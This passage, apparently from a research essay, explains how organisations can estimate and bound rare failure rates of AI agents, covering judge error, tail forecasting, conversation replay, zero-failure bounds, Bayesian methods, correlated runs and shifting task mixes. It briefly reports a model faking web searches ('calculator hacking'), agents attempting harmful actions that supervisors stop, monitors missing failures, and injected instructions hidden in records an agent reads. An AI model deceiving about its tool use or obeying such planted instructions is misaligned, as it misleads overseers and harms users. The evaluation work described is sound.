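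Other studies show how much judges vary. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% at a different task, deciding whether items from two reviews of a scientific paper were similar. A judge with that specificity would flag 3.2% of coding sessions even if no agent had misbehaved. Tang and colleagues used a second model pass to check every episode extracted by the first, and kept only 53.9% of them, so the first pass alone would have nearly doubled the reported number of problems. Human experts then accepted 93% of a sample of the remaining episodes.

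Organisations can have people label a sample of transcripts to measure the judge's error rates rather than assume them, but the sample must be large when the behaviour is rare. Checking the judge against 200 clean sessions would leave a margin of roughly ±1.8 percentage points around the 1.1% estimate, by Lee and colleagues' variance formula, and checking it against 2,000 would still leave about ±0.7 points. Public labelled data could reduce the labelling each organisation has to do, and METR's *MALT* (2025) offers 10,919 agent transcripts partly for this purpose. But people do not always agree on the labels. In Tang and colleagues' study, two researchers gave the same rating for the severity of damage in only 71% of cases, and the model matched their agreed answer in 64%. Deciding what counts as "severe" may be the least certain part of measuring any such rate.

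No correction can recover the true failure rate from a judge that never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a working agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automatic quality gate reported no failures in 100 test conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The gate therefore had a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of 100%, which reduces the correction formula to zero divided by zero. The underlying model had often detected the problems. In a later set of 220 conversations, it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, but nobody had connected the gate to these notes, and it responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks.

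### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a sample

Even a perfectly corrected rate describes only behaviour common enough to appear in the sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to predict rarer failures. Its method relies on the fact that a model can give different replies to the same query, so a query that produced a safe reply once may produce a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. The probability of a harmful reply on any one attempt is the query's elicitation probability, *p*, which is more informative than a single pass or fail.

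The forecast has four steps:

1. Take a sample of queries and estimate *p* for each. Researchers can generate many replies and count the harmful ones, or compute the model's probability of writing one particular harmful reply.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). The score rises with *p*, and its scale makes the most dangerous queries easier to extrapolate from.
3. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores: log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts such a line if the scores have a "Gumbel" tail, one of three general shapes that extremes can take.
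4. Extend the line. The score that one query in *n* exceeds is ψₙ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, and the matching probability is *p*ₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

To see what the line implies, take an invented test of 1,000 queries in which one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. With a Gumbel tail, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.67 and then 1.78. So in a deployment of 100,000 queries, the worst should have a probability of about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%, which is far higher than that of any query in the test.

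Queries less dangerous than the worst one also add to the risk. If each of 100,000 queries had a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply would be about 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the combined risk, using the extended line for the extreme queries and the measured probabilities for the rest.

The main tests of the method used Claude models from 2024 and requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When results from 900 queries were used to forecast the risk of the worst query among 90,000, 86% of misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual figure. Across all test sizes and models, the share was 72%. The forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error, 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a standard bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts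 that were too low 72% of the time.

This is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for most decisions. A shop might accept the risk if it expects one wrongful refund a year, but not if the true figure could be ten. Most of the tests also used the probability of one exact harmful sentence, because calculating it takes little computation. A smaller test sampled whole replies and checked them for a telltale keyword. In that test, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

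### What the forecast takes for granted

The method's main assumption is that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues varied the number of queries but did not study changes in the type. But attackers adapt to the model, and ordinary users try new tasks as models improve. The fit also depends on just ten points, and the trend may not stay straight beyond them. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations over at most three orders of magnitude.

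Rewording a query can greatly change the probability of a harmful reply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a model reword harmful queries in 25 ways without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the probability of a harmful reply from Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most effective rewording. A test set with only the original wording would have made the model look almost perfectly safe on this subject.

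Angell and colleagues also found a way to estimate these probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling, with matching results. They alter a model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version, collect its harmful replies, and weight each one by how much less likely the original model is to write it. If the unsafe version writes a reply 10% of the time and the original 0.01% of the time, that reply counts as one thousandth of a case. Needing fewer replies matters because some models look much safer in a single attempt than in many. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of a set of harmful queries when asked each one once, but when asked each one 10,000 times, it gave a harmful answer at least once to 74% of them.

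Using these estimates, Angell and colleagues accurately forecast the worst-case risk on queries they had held back. But they had split the reworded queries at random, so most of the held-back queries were rewordings of requests also in the test set. The result therefore supports the mathematics of the forecast more than its use on new kinds of request. The technique also requires access to the model's weights, and the study covered only single replies from models that do not reason before answering.

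Forecasting faces further obstacles with agents. To estimate the probability that the shop's agent misuses a credential in a given session, the shop would have to rerun that session many times, with working copies of its code, tools and data. It would also have to define the misbehaviour in advance, because each forecast covers only one behaviour. And if the test sessions never give the agent access to the payment system, extrapolating from their tail provides no information about payments.

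### Replaying real conversations

A forecast's accuracy depends on how closely the test resembles real use, so developers can improve it by testing on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes real conversations with an existing model, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and another model grades it. After the release, the same grading model examines real conversations with the new model, so OpenAI can compare its predictions with what happened. The replayed conversations also give the new model far fewer signs that it is being tested than ordinary evaluations do.

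The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four versions of GPT-5, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. It compared the replays with OpenAI's usual "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had previously caused trouble and cover only disallowed content. In the disallowed-content categories, there were 13 cases where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold from one release to the next. The replays predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted 7 (54%).

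A harder test compared the replay forecast with a baseline that assumed rates would stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, the replay forecast beat this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It did help when rates changed substantially, beating the baseline in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5-fold. Developers most need forecasts for these categories, but nobody knows in advance which ones they will be.

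The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the graders found 35.2, about 21 times as many. The main cause seems to have been a mismatch between the replay system and the live product rather than a change in what users asked. With a perfect replay system, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

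These figures compare what the graders flagged in replays with what they flagged in live use. If a grader consistently misses some kind of deception, the forecast can match the rate flagged in live use even when the true rate is much higher. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their graders often depend on the model's reasoning to identify its intent, and that future models' reasoning may reveal intent less reliably.

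The results also confirm that the rate of misbehaviour depends on when it is measured as well as on the model. In the typical category, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it changed from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions during that time. The conversations came only from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data. They excluded business accounts, API traffic, the coding agent Codex and anything with attached files, and so left out much of the work that agents do.

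Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files, servers and other people's changes. OpenAI tried a version of the method on about 120,000 Codex sessions by its own employees. A second model simulated the tools, using the original session, a copy of the code from that moment, past tool results and read-only access to network services. Another model then tried to distinguish real continuations from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated one for real 49.5% of the time, close to guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of those aids. This makes replaying agents look feasible for a company that holds such detailed records.

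Outsiders rarely have recent private data, so Williams and colleagues repeated the chat study with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for the private data. An independent evaluator could use WildChat to learn something about common misbehaviour in chat, but it contains none of the long tool-using sessions that the shop would care about.

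Sample size limits even the best replay. OpenAI's audit of live conversations could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 only if they occurred more than about three times per 100,000 replies, and only by assuming that any kind that appeared at least ten times would be noticed. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million would have about a 90% chance of containing no case. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, but this would not help with a failure that depends on a tool the previous model never had.

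## How many clean runs are needed before trust is warranted?

The online shop's 500 clean transcripts are strong evidence against a high failure rate, because a coding agent that fails in one session out of ten would almost never get through 500 sessions cleanly. They cannot show that the agent never fails, since an agent that fails once in 10,000 sessions would still have 500 clean sessions about 95% of the time.

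### The bound from zero failures

Let *p* be the failure probability, the chance that one run contains a defined failure. Each run is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so *N* runs are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, provided that the runs are independent and the conditions of use stay the same. Suppose the shop rejects any value of *p* that would produce such a record no more than 5% of the time. The smallest value it can reject satisfies

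(1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05

and solving for *N* gives

*N* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *N* is roughly 3/*p*.

| Failure probability to rule out | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

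The shop can also use the formula in reverse. Its 500 clean runs rule out failure probabilities above about 3/500, or 0.6%. To lower that bound to 0.06%, it would need 5,000 clean runs.

A single failure raises the number of runs needed to rule out a 0.1% failure rate from 2,995 to about 4,740. If the shop changes the agent to fix the fault, some of the earlier runs may no longer count.

### What 95% confidence means

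A statistician would say that the shop has 95% confidence that its agent's failure probability is below 0.6%. This means that if the failure probability were 0.6% or more, at least 95% of such tests would turn up a failure. Many people would read it instead as a 95% chance that the failure probability is below 0.6%. That is a Bayesian statement, which also requires an assumption about how likely different failure probabilities were before the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, call the two notions "radically different", although people use both to make decisions.

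In an invented example, a shop tests 100 agents for 299 runs each, and every agent has a failure probability of exactly 1%. About five of them will have a clean record by luck. The shop could announce 95% confidence that each of these five has a failure probability below 1%, and it would be wrong about all five. Whether a clean record is more likely to come from a good agent or a lucky one depends on how many good agents were in the group.

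The same problem arises when a team tries many versions and keeps the best. If the shop tests 20 configurations of its agent, each with a 1% chance of failure per run, there is a 64% chance that at least one completes 299 runs without failing. The shop should test the winner on fresh runs before relying on its record.

### Small risks over many runs

An agent with a low failure probability per run can still be almost certain to fail over many runs. If each run fails with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 0.5%, this chance is 39% for 100 runs and 99.3% for 1,000. The shop's 500 transcripts do not rule out a failure probability of 0.5%, so its agent could still be almost certain to fail at least once in its next 1,000 runs.

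Managers usually care about the chance of failure over a whole period, so they may prefer to set that first. Suppose the shop wants at most a 10% chance of any failure in the next 1,000 runs. The failure probability per run then has to be about 0.01%, and showing that with 95% confidence takes about 28,400 clean runs. With the same 10% limit and 95% confidence, an organisation needs a clean record about 28 times as long as the period it is planning for, however many runs that period contains.

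### Failures that nobody reported

The calculation so far assumes that a clean run had no failure, but the shop knows only that nobody reported one. If monitoring finds and reports each failure with probability *d*, a run produces a reported failure with probability *dp*, and the number of runs needed rises to about 3/(*dp*).

At the shop's detection rate of 25.2%, supporting the 0.1% claim takes about 11,900 clean runs, and the 500 transcripts rule out only failure probabilities above 2.4%. Reading every flag would double the detection rate and cut the required runs to about 5,900. Reading the extra flags is probably less work than collecting another 6,000 sessions.

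The detection rate used must be the rate for the specific failure in question. A monitor might catch 90% of deleted tests but only 1% of small overpayments, in which case it would take about 300,000 clean runs to support a claim that overpayments happen in fewer than 0.1% of runs. If the monitor cannot detect a kind of failure at all, clean runs provide no evidence about how often it happens.

### Bayesian estimates

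To state a probability that the agent is good, the shop has to say what it believed before it saw the record. Bayesian statistics represents this belief as a prior, a distribution over possible values of the failure probability *p*, and updates it with each observation. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

With this prior, the probability of seeing *N* clean runs, averaged over all values of *p*, is 1/(*N* + 1). The probability of seeing 2*N* clean runs is 1/(2*N* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next *N* runs are clean, given that the first *N* were:

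(*N* + 1) / (2*N* + 1)

For the shop, this is 501/1,001, or just over one half. The chance that the next run is clean is 501/502, or 99.8%. For a 90% chance that the next 1,000 runs are all clean, the shop would need a record of about 9,000 clean runs.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) derived the same result for software that runs continuously. If a program has run for some time without failing, an observer with no prior knowledge should give even odds that it will run for that long again without failing.

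A uniform prior gives nearly the same bound as the earlier formula, with 298 clean runs for the 1% claim instead of 299. Because it treats every failure rate as equally likely, it starts with a 99% belief that the agent fails more than 1% of the time, which is too pessimistic for most commercial agents. The Jeffreys prior, also used to express ignorance, puts more weight on values near 0 and 1. It reduces the requirement for the 0.1% claim from about 3,000 clean runs to about 1,900, with no new evidence about the agent. The choice of prior can therefore decide the result when no failures have been observed, though the data would soon outweigh it if there were many.

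### Conservative Bayesian inference

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to use prior knowledge without inventing a full prior distribution. The assessor states only a belief they can justify, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure probability is no higher than 0.01%." Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method, called conservative Bayesian inference, uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

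Call the engineering goal ε, the prior confidence that the agent meets it θ, and the confidence required after testing *c*. When the tests show no failures, the worst case is easy to describe. If the agent meets the goal, it only just meets it. If it misses the goal, its failure probability is just above the bound *p* that the shop wants to claim, where a bad agent is hardest to expose. The number of clean runs needed is then approximately

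*n* = ln[*c*(1 − θ) / ((1 − *c*)θ)] / (*p* − ε)

Suppose the shop wants 95% confidence that its agent fails in fewer than 0.1% of runs, and its goal was a failure rate of 0.01%. If the shop starts with 90% confidence that the agent meets the goal, it needs about 830 clean runs. With 50%, it needs about 3,270, and with 10%, about 5,710. A strong prior greatly reduces the testing needed, but a weak one can require more clean runs than the ordinary bound does. The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the goal, however long the testing lasts, because the assessor gave no reason to believe that the agent is better than that.

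In the 90% case, the test only raises the shop's confidence from 90% to 95%, so most of the final confidence comes from the prior. The prior therefore needs to rest on evidence rather than a manager's optimism. Zhao and colleagues suggest using simulations, verification of simple safety subsystems, and the history of similar systems that engineers had verified in the same way.

A record of success with earlier agents justifies less confidence than people might expect. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded all *n* times it was used, an observer who starts with a uniform prior should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). To reach 90%, the shop would need eight earlier agents, all built the same way and known to meet the goal. Showing that just one of them met it would take about 30,000 clean runs. The shop could more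 easily justify high confidence in a simple rule, such as a cap on refunds in the payment system, because its engineers can test it directly.

### Why testing alone cannot show extreme reliability

Littlewood and Strigini explain why civil aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours is sensible. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But engineers can't verify the target by observation alone. With no prior knowledge, they would have to see a billion hours without failure to have even odds of another billion. Prior beliefs help only if they are already very strong. In one of the paper's examples, engineers who need a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand must more or less believe in the million hours from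 the start.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate how long it would take to measure a very low failure rate by testing. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission, its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take about 1.14 million years with a single copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

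Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly in a test. If a system gets one input a day in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing shrink to about 16 months. AI agents partly fit this exception, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once. But someone also has to decide whether each result is right, which Butler and Finelli note can take longer than the run. At five minutes per transcript, one reviewer would need about 125 working years to check the three million runs required for a one-in-a-million claim. A language model could read them much faster, but if it wrongly flagged 1% of clean runs, it would raise about 30,000 false alarms, and any failures it missed would increase the number of runs needed.

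Finding and fixing faults improves a system, but with diminishing returns. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the mean time to failure achieved after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. The faults that appear most often show up first, so the remaining ones are rarer and take longer to find. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

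Another approach is to combine imperfect parts. If an agent misbehaves in one run in 1,000, and a separate checker misses one such case in 1,000, harm should get through once in a million runs, provided the two fail independently. In experiments with programs written by separate teams, the gains were much smaller than independence would imply, partly because inputs that are hard for one program tend to be hard for the others. The same could easily happen with an agent and a checker built on similar language models. At failure rates this low, testing cannot establish whether the two fail independently, because measuring how often both fail together takes as many runs as testing the combined system.

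Engineers still consider statistical testing useful. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends it for validating software at the standard's most demanding safety level, but also notes that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Statistical testing works well for more modest targets, which most tasks that organisations give to agents have.

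### The precedent of self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars faced the same problem. In 2016, when Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles, Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* how many miles would be enough to compare such cars with human drivers in the United States.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
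| Miles without a single failure to show a rate no worse than this | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to measure a rate like this to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show that the cars are 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 275 million comes from the zero-failure bound, with miles in place of runs. Measuring a death rate to within 20% takes far more miles because it requires about 96 deaths. The mileage in the last row gives an 80% chance of detecting a real 20% improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the cars' safety by test driving them before release.

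Conservative Bayesian inference changes the first of these figures considerably. Zhao, Robu and colleagues considered a company that aims to make its cars 100 times safer than human drivers. If the company is 90% confident before road testing that it has succeeded, it needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. If it is only 10% confident beforehand, it needs 476 million.

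Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, has since driven far enough to settle part of the question. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an earlier, independent study by IIHS, a US insurers' research institute, covered about 50 million miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes. In Waymo's data, crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less common. The published rates imply about three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Three is a small number, but sampling error alone is very unlikely to raise the expected number above nine, so the improvement is clearly large.

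Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven enough to detect a significant difference. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human driving would have led to about three deaths over the same distance. A record with no deaths would just about rule out a rate worse than the national average, but with one death, the true rate could still be about 60% above that average. The comparison is rough because the national rate includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's analysis covers city streets. To support its expectation of fewer deaths, Waymo cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver.

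Waymo's results for Atlanta show how easily a small sample can mislead. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes there because it had none in 8.6 million miles. At the human rate of 0.22 per million miles, human drivers would have had about two over the same distance, with a 15% chance of having none.

AI agents lack some advantages that made Waymo's figures possible. US rules require Waymo to report every crash with an alleged injury or an airbag deployment, so its detection rate for these outcomes is probably close to 100%. Waymo also adjusts the crash figures for human drivers upward, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. No comparable rule requires a company to count every wrong refund its agents issue. Waymo also collected this evidence by carrying passengers on public roads. It uses a separate safety case, a structured argument based on tests and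 analysis, to decide whether each software release is safe enough. It then uses the mileage to check that process.

### Applications to language models

Researchers have only recently begun to use these methods on language models. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) identifies only two earlier works that went beyond benchmark scores to statistical inference about a model's reliability. One, by Miller at Anthropic, puts confidence intervals around the scores. The other, HiBayES, is a Bayesian model that accounts for relationships between tasks. Neither predicts the probability that a model will complete a given number of future tasks without failure, which is how reliability engineers usually define reliability.

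The new method, HIP-LLM, estimates that chance. It divides tasks into domains, such as coding and law, and divides those into subdomains, such as Python and C++. Results in one subdomain inform the estimates for others in the same domain, and the method weights each subdomain by how often users need it. It starts from a range of priors, so it produces a range of estimates that shows how much the estimate depends on the assessor's assumptions.

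Dividing the record this way can expose gaps. Suppose that 10 of the shop's 500 sessions were database migrations, in which the agent moves data to a new structure. On their own, ten clean migrations rule out only failure probabilities above about 26%. HIP-LLM could lower that figure by using evidence from the other 490 sessions, but only as far as the shop has reason to think an agent that fixes bugs well also migrates data well.

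Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested the method on benchmark datasets and designed it for models that start each task in a fresh session with no memory. They say that agents break this assumption, because the outcome of one step affects the next through memory and tools. An organisation could avoid part of the problem by counting whole sessions instead of steps, as long as the agent carries nothing over between sessions.

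### Setting the number by the harm

To set the number of clean runs for a task, Littlewood and Strigini recommend working out what a software failure would do to the larger system and deriving the required reliability from that. The shop could do this with a simple budget. If it expects *M* runs a year, each failure costs *H*, and it can accept an average loss of *L* a year, the probability of failure per run must be no higher than *L*/(*MH*).

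Suppose the shop expects 2,000 sessions a year and accepts an average loss of $1,000 from each kind of failure.

| Failure | Cost of one failure | Acceptable failure probability | Clean runs needed if monitoring finds every failure | Clean runs needed at a 25.2% detection rate | Time to collect the runs in the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad edit that a colleague reverts | $50 | 1% | 299 | 1,188 | 7 months |
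| Wrong refund that the shop cannot recover | $500 | 0.1% | 2,995 | about 11,900 | 6 years |
| Permanent loss of the customer database | $500,000 | One in a million | about 3 million | about 11.9 million | 5,900 years |

Within a year, the shop could reasonably let the agent edit code on the strength of its record. That record could never justify giving the agent access that might destroy the database, but the shop can use a backup to limit the loss. If the backup reduces the loss from $500,000 to $500 of staff time, destroying the database moves to the same row as the wrong refund, and the required record shrinks by a factor of 1,000. This works only if the agent can't reach the backup and staff have checked that they can restore from it. The British nuclear industry has applied the same principle to software. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines under which engineers may never assume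 that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needs more safety than that must get it from separate protection.

The budget is an average, so it can be met even when there is a small chance of a disastrous loss. A shop that could not survive losing $500,000 should set a stricter limit than the one in the table, or withhold the permission.

The shop can collect evidence before it lets the agent issue refunds on its own. The agent can propose refunds for an employee to approve, and the shop can count every wrong proposal as a failure, even if no money leaves the account. The shop then needs to measure how often employees catch wrong proposals. In the study Anthropic commissioned, testers refused only 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands. If the shop's staff caught wrong refunds at that rate, the shop would need about 22,000 proposals without a reported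 error to support the 0.1% claim.

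## When does a clean record stop applying?

The bound of roughly 3/*N* from *N* clean runs holds only if the runs are independent and the agent and its conditions of use stay the same. Suppose the agent spent all 500 of the online shop's clean sessions fixing bugs in one small part of the code, while a developer approved every command. The bound would still be 0.6%, but it would not apply to the rest of the code or to the agent working alone.

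### Runs that share a cause

Copies of one model have the same faults, but their runs can still be counted separately if each copy gets a task drawn at random from the shop's real work. Each run is then a fair trial of the same failure probability. The count overstates the evidence when many runs involve nearly the same situation. An agent that handles an unusual date format correctly once will probably handle it correctly the next thousand times, so those thousand sessions provide little more evidence than the first.

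Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to work by Kish in 1965. Suppose *N* runs fall into groups of *m* similar runs. Let ρ be the correlation between outcomes in the same group, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. The record then holds about as much information as this number of independent runs:

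effective sample size = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

However large a group grows, it never counts for more than 1/ρ runs. For a million clean runs in 1,000 groups of 1,000, the formula gives:

| Correlation within a group (ρ) | Effective sample size | Failure probability ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |
| 0.01 | about 91,000 | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | about 9,900 | 0.03% |
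| 0.5 | about 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 0.9 | about 1,100 | 0.27% |

Runs that repeat the same task can be highly correlated. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations from 0.59 to 0.95 on a coding benchmark. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations from 0.50 to 0.93 when models rated the same item ten times, so the ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Runs on tasks that are merely similar should be less correlated.

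Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the formula is only an approximation for clean records. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives each group its own failure rate. Under that model, with a correlation of 0.5, the million runs are equivalent to about 7,500 independent runs and rule out failure probabilities above 0.04%. This bound is tighter than 0.15%, but still more than a hundred times weaker than the bound for a million independent runs.

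*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an estimated failure probability can depend on what is counted as a trial. The researchers had three models read the official hazard statements for nine chemical substances, ten times each. The best model, GPT-5-mini, made no mistakes in 90 calls. When the researchers counted each call as a separate trial, the highest estimate of its failure probability across their range of priors was 3.6%. When they counted each substance as one trial, the highest estimate was 33.5%.

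Runs can also depend on one another because easy conditions last a long time. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) used conservative Bayesian inference to find the lowest confidence that a clean record could justify if the assessor had some doubt that the runs were independent. As the number of clean runs grew, that confidence rose, then fell towards zero. A bad system may never fail during a long easy stretch, while even a good system should fail occasionally, so a very long clean record can fit the bad system better. Assuming independence gave the most optimistic result in their example.

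Shared faults also weaken the protection an organisation gets by having one agent check another. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to a second. When both were copies of the same small Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the missions where either did. With models from two different vendors, that figure was still 79%. Both agents in that pair failed on about 33% of missions, compared with the 14% expected if their failures had been independent.

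A handoff exaggerates the effect, because the second agent inherits the first one's mistakes. But in a group of three workers that decided by majority vote, Bhardwaj and colleagues still found an overlap of about 84% between two copies. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a Claude model judged a teammate in the card game Hanabi, and all three were wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Using different tools helps less than one might hope. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) had several coding agents write programs to the same specification, and found 81 pairs of programs in different languages that failed in exactly the same cases.

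### Records made under supervision

When a person stops an agent's bad actions, a clean record reflects both the agent and the person, and the more of those actions the person stops, the less the record reveals about the agent. Suppose the agent attempts something harmful in a share *a* of its runs, and its supervisor stops a share *s* of those attempts. Harm then occurs in *a*(1 − *s*) of runs. The shop's 500 clean sessions show that this rate is below 0.6%. If the developer stopped 90% of harmful attempts, the agent could be making them in up to 6% of runs, and removing the approval step would increase harm tenfold.

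The shop can count each stopped attempt as a failure, as with the proposed refunds, but someone then has to decide whether the action would have done harm. Salako and Muhammad describe the same difficulty with a safety monitor that makes a car brake. If the car brakes and nothing happens, that does not show that braking was necessary. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened without braking, and the answer depends on their simulation. This is easier for the shop because it can often run a refused command on a copy of its database.

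Test cars with safety drivers have produced many records of this kind. Developers count disengagements, the occasions when the driver takes over or the software hands back control. Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety decisions directly on extrapolated trends in disengagements per mile. One problem with such trends is that the rate also depends on the driver. A nervous driver takes over sooner than a trusting one, so the rate can fall as drivers become more trusting, even if the car stays the same. Waymo's crash figures avoid this problem because they cover driving with no human at the wheel.

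Intervention counts for coding agents are just as ambiguous. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that its staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August and 3.3 times in December. The agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same months, so improvement probably explains some of the fall, but the intervention counts alone could not have shown this.

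A product update can also change how an agent is supervised without changing the model. A team that switches to Claude Code's auto mode stops approving most actions itself, so it can't assume that the agent's earlier record still applies, even if the model and tasks stay the same.

### New tasks and new surroundings

An agent's average failure rate can rise even if the agent has not changed. Suppose the shop's 500 sessions were 88% bug fixes, 10% third-party software upgrades and 2% database migrations, and the agent's real failure rates are those in the table. The shop is pleased with the results and gives the agent many more migrations.

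| Task | Failure probability | Share of old work | Contribution to old average | Share of new work | Contribution to new average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 0.1% | 88% | 0.088% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Software upgrade | 0.5% | 10% | 0.05% | 20% | 0.10% |
| Database migration | 5% | 2% | 0.10% | 30% | 1.50% |
| All tasks | | 100% | 0.24% | 100% | 1.65% |

The average failure rate rises about sevenfold. The old record gives little warning of this, because an agent with these failure rates would have about a 30% chance of completing the original 500 sessions without a failure.

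The shop can still bound the failure rate on the new work if it knows the old and new mixes of tasks. If no type of task becomes more than *c* times as common, and the failure rate within each type stays the same, the average failure rate rises by at most a factor of *c*. Migrations have become 15 times as common, so the 0.6% bound becomes 9%. For a task that never occurred in the old record, such as paying refunds, *c* is infinite and there is no bound. Kaur similarly points out that all the harm in real use could come from inputs that a safety test almost never includes.

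Failure rates within a type of task can change too. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, kept the tasks the same and changed only what surrounded them. They took 618 tasks in a simulated set of everyday apps and added up to four hazards to each:

- a message from someone with no authority over the task, asking the agent to change it
- an instruction hidden in a record that the agent has to read
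- a request to change something in an app that the task does not involve
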